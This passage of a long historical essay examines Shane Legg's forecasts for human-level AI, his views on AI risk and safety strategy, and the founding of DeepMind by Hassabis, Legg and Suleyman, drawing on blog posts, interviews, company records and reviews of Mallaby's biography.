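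This plan joins a learned model of the world to a system that seeks reward, much as AIXI joins a predictor to a planner. But Legg doesn't mention AIXI in the post, and he defends the plan using only neuroscience and machine learning. When a reader asked what the brain could contribute, he answered that many people had told him reinforcement learning had nothing to do with general AI, and that its presence in the brain was a good hint that they were wrong. Someone who already believed in AIXI would have welcomed that hint, but any neuroscientist could have noticed it.

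### Where the forecast began

Press reports from 2023 give conflicting dates for the forecast. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved In 5 Years* dates its first announcement to 2011. A report reposted by Windows 10 News Info dates the idea to 2001 and its publication to the very end of 2011.

The 2011 date refers to a post of 31 December that year, but Legg wrote there that he was again leaving his prediction unchanged, so he must have made it earlier. In a post of 7 December 2009, he wrote that 2025 had been his prediction for "the last 10 years". In late 2010, he called it his longest-running prediction and dated it to 1999. These two statements agree and are earlier than the press reports, so 1999 is the best date for the forecast of 2025. That date still rests on Legg's memory, as nothing from 1999 confirms it.

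In 2009 Legg first put his beliefs about when human-level AI would arrive into numbers. His most likely year (the mode) was 2025 and his average (the mean) was 2028. An average of 2028 isn't the same as a 50% chance by 2028, which is the forecast that newspapers repeat. He first gave that forecast in 2011, when an interviewer who was emailing experts about the risks of AI asked him for the years by which he saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence. Legg answered 2018, 2028 and 2050.

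### The shape of the distribution

In 2010 and 2011 Legg described his forecast for human-level AI as log-normal, with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. This means the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the waiting time itself has a long tail of late dates. The tail makes the mean later than the mode, and the median, the date with an even chance on either side, falls between them.

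The mean and mode determine the whole curve once its starting date is known. Legg's posts don't give one, but 2010 is a natural guess, which puts the mean 18 years away and the mode 15. If σ is the spread of the bell curve, the mean divided by the mode equals e^(1.5σ²). That ratio is 1.2, so σ is about 0.35. The median is the mean divided by e^(0.5σ²), or about 16.9 years, which falls near the start of 2027. The 10% and 90% points are about 2021 and 2036.

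In his 2009 post, Legg also gave a 90% range of 2018 to 2036, which fits the guess of 2010 as the starting year. With that start, the narrowest range that holds 90% of the calculated curve is 2018 to about 2037. A 1999 start would give a range of about 2015 to 2040, which fits much worse.

| Version | Early end | Middle | Late end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg's post, December 2009 | 2018 | mode 2025, mean 2028 | 2036 |
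| Log-normal curve started in 2010 (calculated) | 2021 (10%) | 2027 (50%) | 2036 (90%) |
| Interview, 2011 | 2018 (10%) | 2028 (50%) | 2050 (90%) |

Legg's interview answers also fit a log-normal curve fairly well, but with a spread about twice as large as that of the calculated curve. He put the chance of human-level AI by 2018 at 10%, while the calculated curve gives less than 2%. He gave a 10% chance that it would come after 2050, compared with less than 1% on the calculated curve. Both estimates assume that no disaster interrupts progress, so that assumption doesn't explain the difference.

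Legg gave the narrow curve again at the end of the same year, so he doesn't seem to have changed his mind in between. More likely, he was sure of the centre of his forecast but less sure of the tails, and his answer depended on how the question was worded. Only the centre of his forecast stayed the same.

Carl Shulman, a commenter on the 2009 post, had objected to the narrow range. He argued that other people with similar ability and knowledge would give quite different dates, so anyone 90% sure of an 18-year window needed to explain why the others were wrong. Legg replied that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about general AI and also thought about the growth of computing. The few he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted there was probably some selection bias in whom he asked. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT expert in both AI and neuroscience,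 who disagreed very strongly. Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right," and added that Tenenbaum's field, cognitive science, was unlikely to help much, though he said he hadn't had a lot of exposure to it.

Shulman had the stronger argument in this exchange. Legg explained why he trusted his own approach, but not why he trusted it enough to leave only about a 10% chance outside those 18 years. Someone who gives weight to informed disagreement would give estimates closer to the interview answers.

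### How the forecast has fared

At the end of 2011, Legg added a shorter-term prediction. He expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned rather than programmed. It would also solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

After the eight years, researchers had systems that had learned versions of each ability, but one reader who looked into it knew of no attempt to combine them all in one system. The closest match was Gato, a single DeepMind network from 2022 that was trained on many kinds of task. Some readers counted it as a near hit, and one argued that a determined team could have built something similar by 2019. That may well be right, but Legg predicted that he would see such a system, so his prediction was about three years early at best. He was right about the kind of system, which was far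 from obvious in 2011.

The year Legg had originally considered most likely, 2025, also passed. In 2009 he had joked that sceptics would deny the arrival of human-level AI when it happened. In September 2026 he himself said it was premature to declare that AGI had been achieved, despite claims by executives at Nvidia and OpenAI, according to CNA's summary of a Financial Times report. This doesn't refute the distribution he published, since the calculated curve gives only about a 48% chance of arrival by that month.

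Legg kept repeating his estimate of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He gave it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2023 and, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, to the mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry in December 2025. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with it.

Two months later, in November 2026, Legg raised the figure from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia, a business news site. The site links the change to a run of AI results in mathematics and physics that month. They included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, which the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with the company's Claude model. The proof had passed a series of independent technical checks by 27 November, though the institute that offers a prize for it had not yet recognised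 it. Inc. Russia reports no explanation from Legg, so the link to these results may be the site's own. Its wording also doesn't make clear whether the deadline is the start of 2028 or some point during that year. The earlier deadline would make the 65% estimate much bolder, because it would leave only about 13 months.

### What a constant forecast is worth

Legg's forecast date for human-level AI was 26 years away in 1999 and about two years away in 2026, so it does not fit the common complaint that human-level AI is always about 20 years away. He kept to the forecast in 2009, when he said that most general AI researchers he knew avoided the term in their papers for fear of looking like cranks.

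But the meaning of 50% by 2028 changes as 2028 gets closer. On the calculated curve, if no human-level AI had appeared by October 2023, the chance of its appearing by the end of 2028 was just under 50%, which matches Legg's answer to Patel almost exactly. If none had appeared by the end of 2025, the chance falls to about 34%, and by September 2026 to about 28%. By keeping his estimate at 50% through those years, Legg was giving human-level AI a considerably higher chance of arriving by 2028 than his old curve did. The progress of AI in those years could justify that.

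Legg may also have changed what he was forecasting. In 2009 he forecast "roughly human level" AI. By 2025 his 50% estimate was for "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can typically do. He expected full AGI, which covers the whole range of human thought including its greatest achievements, three to six years later. The 2009 wording is too loose to show which he meant then. If he meant minimal AGI, his forecast has hardly changed, but if he meant something nearer to full AGI, his central date has slipped to between 2031 and 2034.

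Most people who made predictions about AI gave nothing as exact as Legg's mean, mode and 90% range, so his forecast is at least much easier to test than theirs. *AI timeline predictions* (Armstrong 2012) describes the data behind a study of such predictions that Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published that year. Sotala and others had collected every prediction they could find from Turing's time onward and kept 257. Only 95 could be read as dates for human-level AI, and few of those were explicit.

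The same collection can be used to test the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive in time for them to benefit from it. In the discussion under *AI timeline predictions*, one contributor assumed that everyone lives to 80 and checked whether each forecast fell within the forecaster's lifetime. It did for 31 predictions and didn't for 34. Counting only each person's first forecast, it did for 19 of 46. These counts give no sign of a general tendency to predict AI within one's own lifetime. Legg's date fell well within his expected lifetime, so he could still have been biased, but the counts weaken the case for assuming it.

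Legg's contemporaries in the field were less sure than he was. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed experts at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (Baum, *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page*). Of the 21 who answered, 15 expected a computer to pass the Turing test by the 2040s (Elhefnawy 2010, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*). A significant share chose "never" for some milestones, especially superhuman intelligence. The experts disagreed about which milestones would come first, but agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the others (AI Impacts, *AGI-09 Survey*).

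The respondents had chosen to attend a conference on general AI, so they were probably more optimistic than most. An earlier poll of 26 contributors to a report on new technologies, backed by the US National Science Foundation, gave a median of 2085 for AI equivalent to a human brain. Legg's 2009 range ends in 2036. By 2026 his date looked far better than 2085, but this may be partly luck, and the forecast can't be confirmed until human-level AI arrives. Legg is also only one forecaster, and he could have kept the same date for 27 years through either good judgement or a refusal to update.

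### How dangerous Legg thought it would be

Legg ends his thesis by asking whether building intelligent machines is a good idea. He says only that it isn't obvious that every approach will fail, without claiming that any particular one will work. He expects that once someone credibly demonstrates general intelligence in a machine, someone will soon build a much larger one. He then quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design an even better one, and machines would soon leave human intelligence far behind.

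The danger follows partly from Legg's definition of intelligence, because the ability to achieve a vast range of goals is a form of power. Legg partly disagrees with Lord Acton's remark that absolute power corrupts absolutely. He thinks power is neutral and amplifies its holder's intentions, so a super intelligent machine could bring either a nightmare or great prosperity. Since the definition doesn't specify the goals, the outcome depends on which goals people choose for the machine and whether they succeed in giving it those goals. Legg doesn't pursue the problem of giving a machine the intended goals in the thesis, and he doesn't estimate the probability of disaster.

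Legg advised starting early because technology has historically advanced in leaps while moral ideas have followed slowly. People debated even gender and racial equality for centuries. He praised the Singularity Institute but noted that its main researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had published none of his writings in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. He also reported that Nick Hay, a doctoral student connected with the institute, was examining whether AIXI could help people study the safety of intelligent machines, and he hoped his own introduction to AIXI would encourage more of this work. Legg was thus linking universal AI theory to the dangers of AI two years before DeepMind existed.

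By late 2009 Legg was less hopeful that the preparation would be ready in time. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, described the last slide of a talk Legg gave to about 50 people in London on 31 October. The slide assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would perform 10^15 operations a second, researchers would have powerful algorithms such as deep belief networks, and scientists would understand reinforcement learning in the brain fairly well. Many groups would then be working on brain-like general AI, and some would get promising results and access to supercomputers a thousand times faster. The problem, according to the last line, was that there would be no practical theory of "Friendly AI", the Singularity Institute's term for AI that stays safe for humans however intelligent it becomes.

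The scenario is a race between two kinds of progress, and the jump in computing power makes it frightening. An algorithm that is nearly human-level on a desktop machine might far exceed that level on a supercomputer, with results that Wood calls possibly completely unpredictable. Legg didn't show that a thousand times more computing power would have this effect, and in the 2011 interview he allowed that it might not, because even an ideal algorithm might gain less and less from each increase.

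The interviewer in 2011 also asked Legg how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction. Legg thought humans would probably go extinct eventually, with technology playing some part, but that this might take a million years. He said he didn't know the probability of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He considered prolonged suffering quite unlikely, because a super intelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would probably do it efficiently.

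Legg's 5% and 50% figures for the risk to humanity assume that AI is done badly, because that is what the interviewer asked about. The overall risk also depends on how likely AI is to be done well, which Legg didn't estimate. The range is so wide that it mostly reflects ignorance. He ranked the risks more clearly, calling AI his "number 1 risk for this century" and putting an engineered disease a close second, though he said he knew little about that risk.

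Legg also had a view of how things might go wrong. He suspected that a team of people who understood a human-level machine would scale it up well beyond human level, and that the machine would be likely to start improving itself only after that. From there progress "could be very fast, could be impossible", and he thought nobody knew which.

### From danger to building

The Singularity Institute shared Legg's worry that AI might soon be dangerous. As he understood it, the institute thought building AI was so dangerous that the only hope was a single, centrally coordinated project aiming at a provably correct system. In an August 2009 blog post, quoted in *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, Legg argued that betting on one such heavily constrained project meant almost certain failure. He proposed a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital fund, backing several promising teams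 and dropping those that made no progress. It would also develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, everyone would concentrate on making its design as safe as possible.

Legg wrote this before DeepMind existed, so he didn't invent the argument afterwards to justify the company. He described a fund with rival teams rather than a single company like DeepMind, but his case for building AI applies to both.

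The size of the risk matters little to this case for founding a company. Suppose that badly done AI has some fixed chance of killing everyone. Founding a company helps if it makes badly done AI less likely and harms if it makes it more likely, whether that chance is 5% or 50%. The size of the risk determines how much is at stake, but the decision depends on beliefs about other developers, safety research and one's own conduct.

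Legg believed that others would build general AI whether or not he did. Hardware was improving everywhere, and the Halloween scenario has many groups working on general AI by the early 2020s. Wood agreed that steering this research towards safety would be very hard, because groups in many parts of the world were doing it independently. In 2009, however, Legg said that he knew very few people who combined the relevant interests. In such a small field, one well-funded and capable company could change the timing considerably. His belief was therefore more convincing about the 2020s than about 2010, when he had to act on it.

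He also doubted that anyone could solve safety first. In the interview he called it "a bit of a chicken and egg issue" because researchers didn't agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level machine would work, which made it hard to make one safe. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying, but expected abstract analysis to be very shaky without a concrete understanding of general AI. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell made a similar point that year in a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype (GiveWell, 2011). Karnofsky thought there was a good chance that new tools for thinking about intelligence would make the Singularity Institute's work obsolete before general AI arrived.

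This doubt is reasonable, and it supports doing some research on how general AI might work, but it doesn't establish that someone has to build it. One reader of the interview replied that people could study a range of designs, verify that they were safe, and only then explore within that range. Legg's thesis offers some support for this, since AIXI is an exact design that nobody can run, and he had hoped people would use it to study safety. But AIXI's safety may reveal little about a neural network modelled on the brain, which by 2009 was the kind of machine Legg expected.

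The weakest part of the plan to concentrate on safety once a team makes serious progress is its assumption that enough time will remain before the danger arrives. Legg had warned in his thesis that waiting until intelligent machines seemed likely would leave too little time, and he admitted in the interview that self-improvement might be very fast. Developing safety ideas in the background reduces the problem, but he expected no practical theory by the early 2020s. If scaling up depends on a team of people, as he suspected, that team can stop. But the plan works only if they recognise the moment, agree to stop, and have no rival about to pass them.

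A careful founder might still be an improvement on a careless one, but good intentions don't prevent mistakes. A commenter in *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?* listed ways even a talented team devoted to safety could do more harm than good. It might accidentally create a dangerous machine while experimenting, make a philosophical or programming error, leak its advances to others, or start an arms race. The commenter was addressing the Singularity Institute, but the list applies more strongly to a company whose main work is building general AI.

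Legg also feared an arms race. He told the interviewer that awareness of the risk was too low, but that raising it could backfire if large companies or governments began to panic in secret. He wanted much more money spent on reducing the risk, but warned that money alone might make things worse because he saw the main problem as cultural. New companies can also feed an arms race. *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* starts from a real $15 million investment in the AI company Vicarious and supposes that it prompts $450 million of similar projects over ten years. If a third of that pays for basic research on making AI more capable, it would fund about 1,500 person-years of work, with no strong incentive for safety.

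The 450 million dollars and its consequences are hypothetical, but the mechanism is plausible, and Legg didn't answer it in the arguments he published in 2009 and 2011. His case for founding a company depends on its benefit to safety outweighing how much it sped up the race, and he estimated neither. In September 2026, with the race well under way, he said a proposal by Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, to slow the release of the most advanced models was "worth considering".

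## How Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman set general intelligence as DeepMind's goal

In August 2009 Legg was proposing a fund that would back several rival AI teams. In September 2010 he, Hassabis and Suleyman were setting up a single company, led by Hassabis. Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), is the fullest account of the founding. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours and also interviewed his rivals, academic mentors, business partners and "estranged cofounder", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. That cofounder is Suleyman, who later left DeepMind and became head of Microsoft AI.

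Mallaby's access makes the book valuable, but his witnesses were recalling events from about 15 years earlier and knew that the company had succeeded. Hassabis was also still running Google DeepMind when the book came out in March 2026. He stepped down to become its chairman that August, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026).

Second-hand accounts of the book need more caution. Legg gave his 5% and 50% estimates of an AI catastrophe in a single answer, and only for AI that is done badly, but *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a long summary on tianpan.co, says his estimates ranged between those figures at various times. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes most of the book as carefully researched but notes that Mallaby got an Oxford institute's name wrong.

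The sparser records from 2009 and 2010 consist of lecture notices, blog posts by audience members, an interview and the British register of companies. They contain almost nothing of what the founders said in private, but nobody wrote them with DeepMind's later success in mind.

### How Hassabis and Legg met

Hassabis and Legg met in 2009 at the Gatsby Unit, where Legg was a postdoctoral researcher, according to tianpan.co. Mallaby says they bonded at a lecture that year. The most likely candidate is Legg's talk on 31 October at Birkbeck College in London, which David Wood chaired for a group of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to extend human abilities.

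Legg wrote the announcement, in which he asked what had become of AI's original aim of building an intelligent machine, and whether anyone had made progress even on working out what intelligence is. He suggested that a clearer idea of the goal might lead to better ideas about how to reach it. His programme covered the definition of intelligence, AIXI, MC-AIXI (a simplified version of AIXI that a computer can run), and whether building a super intelligent machine is a good idea.

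If Hassabis attended the talk, he heard Legg's whole outlook in one afternoon, and the theory was part of their partnership from the beginning. The talk matches the lecture Mallaby describes in year, speaker and subject. But the notices for it don't mention Hassabis, and Legg may have given other lectures in London that year. Wood told a reader that the group usually put videos of its meetings online, so a recording might confirm what Legg said, though it probably wouldn't show who attended.

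In 2026 Hassabis said that he and Legg had been discussing AGI for "20+ years", which would put their first conversations in 2006 or before, when Legg was a doctoral student in Switzerland. No record from the time supports that date, so Hassabis was probably rounding up from the 17 years since 2009.

The date Hassabis and Legg met matters for tracing who influenced whom. If they met in 2009, Hassabis had no part in the thesis Legg finished in 2008, and Legg had not encouraged any goals Hassabis held before they met. If they had been talking since 2006, their ideas would be much harder to separate.

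### What Hassabis already wanted

Mallaby said at the book's launch (the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows Book Launch Series*) that Hassabis was obsessed with AI in his teens, when AI couldn't recognise a picture of a cat. His games also involved artificial minds. According to tianpan.co, his studio's main project, *Republic: The Revolution*, was supposed to simulate an Eastern European state of about a million citizens, each with their own beliefs, routines and loyalties. The version released in 2003 had one city and ten factions. The studio closed in April 2005.

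That year Hassabis decided to move from the narrow AI of his games to general intelligence, according to *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence*, a Kurzweil Library interview from 12 August 2010. He chose a doctorate in neuroscience because he felt it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint". Millicosm's *Book Review*, another review of Mallaby's biography, adds as a reason that writing behaviour rules for game characters had convinced him such rules couldn't lead to powerful AI.

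In his doctoral research, Hassabis found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain essential for memory, also had trouble imagining new experiences. This suggested that remembering and imagining use the same machinery, which recombines pieces of the past into possible futures. According to tianpan.co, Hassabis drew a design principle from this, that a general intelligence needs an internal model of the world in which it can try things out.

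The idea closely resembles AIXI, which also predicts the results of each possible course of action and then chooses among them. But Hassabis reached it by studying patients with amnesia, while Legg reached it through mathematics. A DeepMind program that plans with a learned model of the world could therefore have its origins in either man's work.

The date of 2005 calls for caution because Hassabis gave the interview about a year after meeting Legg, and "AGI" was a term from Legg's circle. Hassabis may have used a newly learned name for an older ambition. But his years of doctoral work in neuroscience are better evidence of that ambition than any word he later used for it.

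Legg may not have been Hassabis's first choice of partner. According to Millicosm, Hassabis turned to him because David Silver, a friend from Cambridge who had co-founded the games studio, still felt burned by the experience. Silver had meanwhile gone to the University of Alberta to study reinforcement learning under Richard Sutton. If this account is right, Hassabis was looking for someone who shared his ambition, and Legg, a theorist of universal AI, was available.

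### How Suleyman joined

Suleyman's best friend was Hassabis's younger brother. According to tianpan.co, Hassabis pitched the idea for the company to Suleyman over a game of poker. Suleyman had no technical training or publications, but he knew how institutions worked, having set up a charity and then advised organisations such as the United Nations and the World Bank on social problems.

The people who told Mallaby about the poker game had probably told the story before, and the friendship is a more reliable explanation of why Suleyman joined. He is also unlikely to have joined because of Legg's theory, which the summary doesn't mention in connection with him.

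### The 2010 Singularity Summit

In August 2010, a few weeks before DeepMind existed, Hassabis and Legg both spoke in San Francisco at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference. The titles of their talks reflect different approaches to intelligence. Hassabis's was "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI", and Legg's was "Universal measures of intelligence", according to *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010).

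Hassabis explained his approach to The Kurzweil Library two days before he spoke. He used "systems neuroscience" to mean the study of the brain's algorithms rather than how individual neurons and chemicals carry them out. He wanted to know how the brain acquires knowledge, and how it gets from seeing an image to thinking about what the image shows. No good machine learning method could do this for abstract information, such as what a city is or how heavy something is. He and his colleagues at University College London were looking for the brain's method with techniques ranging from brain scans to single-cell recordings, and they planned to implement what they found in an AGI system.

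Machine intelligence might work quite differently from the brain, because silicon doesn't have the brain's physical constraints. Hassabis therefore rejected projects that tried to copy the brain in detail, such as Blue Brain in Switzerland and IBM's SyNAPSE. He thought that approach would take at least 50 years to produce AGI. His example of a better one was HMAX, an image-recognition system that Tomaso Poggio had developed at MIT from studies of vision.

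HTMWatch (2010) reported that Hassabis used the talk to criticise traditional AI for ignoring the brain for decades, though it was the only known example of high-level intelligence. He argued for a middle way between that tradition and brain simulation, which he thought had taught people about the brain's wiring but not its functions. He also said that brain-inspired learning methods, including deep belief networks, had made significant progress. The blogger had a reason to stress that part, because he followed the company Numenta, which was developing one of these methods. But Legg had also placed his hopes in deep belief networks in a blog post the previous December.

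In his talk, Legg presented a practical test based on his formula for intelligence. Bayesian Investor's *Quantifying Artificial Intelligence* (2010), a blog post written days later, called the talk the summit's most interesting. The test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, ran a program automatically through more than 1,000 environments. Legg had tried it on a version of AIXI that estimates the value of its actions from random samples of possible futures. He didn't say exactly which environments counted, explaining that this would take a 50-page paper. He said he had done much of the work in the previous week.

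So Legg was still developing the theory of universal AI after his doctorate, in the month before DeepMind's incorporation, when he was also interested in the brain. The theory was not new to this audience, because Hutter had lectured on the foundations of intelligent agents at the previous year's summit. The New Atlantis (2009), which covered that lecture live, reported that Hutter spent the first ten minutes on Ockham's razor, induction and Turing machines.

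### Peter Thiel and the first investors

The summit also led to funding. According to Millicosm, Legg introduced Hassabis there to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to Peter Thiel, a PayPal co-founder and technology investor. That account is a reviewer's retelling of Mallaby, who relied largely on memories. The company's records don't mention any introduction, but they confirm that Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, invested early.

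Luke Nosek joined DeepMind's board on 23 February 2011, according to Companies House's *People for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*. A DeepMind spokesperson later told Pulse that he represented Founders Fund. Companies House's *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* lists share issues on 22 December 2010 and two days after Nosek joined the board. The timing of the second issue suggests that it was at least part of the Founders Fund investment. DeepMind's *Annual Return* (2012) lists Founders Fund III, one of the firm's funds, as a shareholder.

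Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who worried about the risks of AI, was not one of DeepMind's original backers, though he is often listed as one beside Thiel. According to a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, evidently by Tallinn himself, he wasn't in the first round, but his investment fund joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. He became a director on 23 December 2011.

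According to *Book review*, Thiel liked the investment partly because it was clearly contrarian, and he stopped investing by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer understood the complaint about price but found it bizarre to call DeepMind mainstream in 2012. If contrarianism was the attraction, Thiel valued the unfashionable aim of building general intelligence, which he could have done without having any opinion of AIXI.

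### The company on the register

The company began on 23 September 2010 as Friars 2022 Limited and kept that name until 15 November, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*. Its first director was a solicitor, Tom Pickthorn, who shared a Cambridge address with the firm that acted as company secretary. This looks like a ready-made company that the founders took over. On 7 December Hassabis, who gave his occupation as "neuroscientist", replaced Pickthorn as director, and Suleyman became secretary.

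Legg and Suleyman became directors on 23 December 2011, more than a year after Hassabis, so Hassabis was the only founder on the board when the first outside investor arrived. Legg's later appointment doesn't make him less of a founder, since a person can start a company and work for it without being a director.

| From | Directors | Founders on the board |
|---|---|---|
| 7 December 2010 | Hassabis | 1 of 1 |
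| 23 February 2011 | Hassabis, Luke Nosek, David Gammon | 1 of 3 |
| 23 December 2011 | Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, Nosek, Jaan Tallinn | 3 of 5 |
| 11 June 2013 | the same five and Bart Swanson | 3 of 6 |

DeepMind's spokesperson told Pulse that "the founders always held a board majority". According to the appointment dates, they didn't hold a majority of seats for most of 2011, when only one of the three directors was a founder, or after June 2013, when founders held exactly half the seats. They could still have held a majority of votes if some directors had more than one, which the list of directors wouldn't show.

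From early 2011, the founders had to keep the support of outside investors, which would have been hard if those investors had wanted a quick product. But Founders Fund had backed a plan to build general intelligence, and Tallinn joined the board because he had invested in the same plan, so neither had an obvious reason to change the company's goal.

### The wording of the goal

The company's best-known mission statement is "solve intelligence". The phrase isn't in the titles of the 2010 talks, the August interview or the company's register entry, which lists its business only as research and experimental development in natural sciences and engineering. The earliest dated wording of the goal is in the interview and the title of Hassabis's talk, where he describes a plan to build AGI from the brain's algorithms. He was describing his research at University College London, though this was only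 six weeks before the company was founded.

In that wording the goal is AGI and the method is neuroscience combined with machine learning. "Solve intelligence" mentions neither the method nor machines, so a scientist could take it to mean explaining how minds work and an engineer could take it to mean building one. It also leaves out reward, a range of environments and any way to tell when the company has succeeded, all of which Legg's definition would have supplied. A slogan has to be short, so the omission is weak evidence against Legg's influence, but the phrase doesn't support the idea that he wrote the goal.

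### What each founder meant by it

Legg had his formal definition of intelligence and a date in mind for human-level AI. The definition does not specify how the machine works, so even an enormous table of stored answers would count as intelligent if it led to success.

According to a summary on tianpan.co, Hassabis treats AGI much as a physicist treats a particle accelerator, as an instrument for investigating reality, and has compared science to "reading the mind of God". The summary also says that a system that recognises patterns but can't imagine consequences is only "a very sophisticated lookup table" and isn't really general. That wording may be the summary's own. If it does reflect Hassabis's view, he and Legg disagreed about whether a machine's inner workings matter to its intelligence.

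The disagreement had little effect on what they would build. Nobody can fill in a lookup table that covers every situation, so a real machine has to learn and generalise. Legg and Hassabis both expected it to use some form of learned model and were willing to base its design on the brain.

According to tianpan.co, Suleyman was concerned with health, fairness and governance, and he wanted to deploy AI usefully and quickly. Millicosm writes that Legg talked about radically extending human life and Hassabis dreamed of solving protein folding, while Suleyman asked nurses what they needed and learned that it was better pagers. The reviewer concludes that Suleyman never believed in superintelligence. This may be too strong, because someone can believe in a distant goal and still want to solve practical problems first, and *Book review* credits him with a consistent interest in the larger risks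 of AI.

The phrase "general intelligence" could cover all three founders' purposes as long as the company had little to deploy. Building it would give Hassabis the instrument he wanted and Legg the machine he wanted, and Suleyman could expect it to help with social problems. They would have to choose between these purposes only when the company had to decide which projects to fund.

### Where Legg and Hassabis already agreed

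Legg had argued for studying the brain before he came to London. In section 7.2 of his thesis, he discusses brain research as one way people might build an intelligent machine. He also suggests that one learning mechanism may operate across the whole neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles sight, hearing, movement and language.

This suggestion links neuroscience to universal AI. If the brain learns everything with one mechanism, an AI builder who understood it would have a general learner, and would not need to copy a separate mechanism for each ability, such as vision or language. That learner would be much weaker than AIXI's predictor but would resemble it in handling every kind of data the same way. The idea would appeal to someone who already believed that a single agent could learn any task, though a neuroscientist could hold it for purely biological reasons.

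Hassabis was looking for the brain's algorithms, independent of the hardware that runs them, which fits this idea well. He and Legg differed more over how useful neuroscience could be. In late 2009 Legg had doubted that research on the cortex would help AI builders soon. The following summer Hassabis still planned to extract the algorithms himself with brain scans and recordings, though he gave no date for finishing.

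At a seminar in Oxford in March 2010, Legg took a position closer to Hassabis's, arguing that the brain's architecture "provides useful design insights" for general AI. By then he had worked alongside neuroscientists for more than a year and had known Hassabis for some months, so the change of emphasis could have come from the Gatsby Unit, from Hassabis or from Legg's own thesis. Hassabis may well have influenced Legg as much as Legg influenced him.

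### What Legg supplied

Legg might have brought DeepMind its goal of general intelligence, the definition of that intelligence, the sense of urgency and the contacts who funded the company.

Hassabis had turned to general intelligence by 2005, and perhaps in his teens, so he didn't need Legg to give him the aim. But Legg could have strengthened it. He had been committed to general AI for years, had worked for Goertzel and had helped to popularise the term AGI, which Hassabis used in the title of his 2010 talk. According to tianpan.co, mainstream computer scientists in 2009 regarded anyone who talked seriously about AGI with something between scepticism and pity. Hassabis therefore had reason to value a colleague with a doctorate on the subject and a mathematical proof that at least an ideal version could exist.

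Some of the evidence for Hassabis's and Legg's aims comes from events whose audiences wanted to hear about AGI. Legg's emphasis changed with his listeners. He spoke to the London transhumanists about AIXI and whether to build it, to an Oxford seminar about the architecture of the brain, and to the summit about a test of machine intelligence. Hassabis presumably adjusted his pitch too, since a contrarian investor and a friend with a background in charity work would be attracted by different arguments. What he said at the summit is therefore a poor guide to his aims on its own. His four years on a neuroscience doctorate are better evidence, because they took much more time and effort than a talk.

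Legg was the only founder with a formal definition of intelligence, which he was presenting in public weeks before DeepMind was incorporated. When Hassabis described the company's goal in August 2010, he listed abilities of the brain that AI lacked, such as forming abstract concepts. He didn't mention average performance, reward or a range of environments, which are all parts of Legg's definition. Nothing from 2010 shows the company adopting that definition, though it could have done so later, when it had to explain what its programs were for.

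It is harder to say whether the urgency came from Legg or Hassabis. Legg expected human-level AI in the 2020s and thought it could be very dangerous, which was a reason to start in 2010 and not leave the matter to universities. According to tianpan.co, Hassabis had already sensed the same stakes. While working on his doctorate he read *Ender's Game*, a novel about a gifted boy whom adults train to save humanity, and felt that someone had finally written a book about him. He also hoped to build AGI within his lifetime, but his only published figure from that summer was the 50 years he allowed for copying the brain in detail. Legg may well have persuaded him that AGI would come much sooner. But Legg based his dates on computer hardware and neuroscience, so in that case his forecasts influenced the company and the theory of universal intelligence played little part.

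The two men also disagreed about how to respond to the danger. Legg had argued in 2009 against betting on one centrally coordinated project. *Book review* quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared its assumption that a single leading project offered the best chance of safe AI. Hassabis imagined bringing elite scientists together in a secluded research centre, much like the Manhattan Project. As a single laboratory that tried to gather the best people, DeepMind resembled his plan much more than Legg's fund of competing teams.

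Legg's best-supported contribution is his contacts. In March 2010 he chaired a session on universal search at a conference on artificial general intelligence, according to the programme of AGI-10 (2010). Universal search is a family of methods that look for solutions by trying out programs. Schmidhuber, who had co-supervised Legg's thesis, was an author of three of the session's papers. The Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky was the main researcher, had given the thesis a prize. When Hassabis and Legg needed money, Legg could introduce Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who could introduce them both to Thiel.

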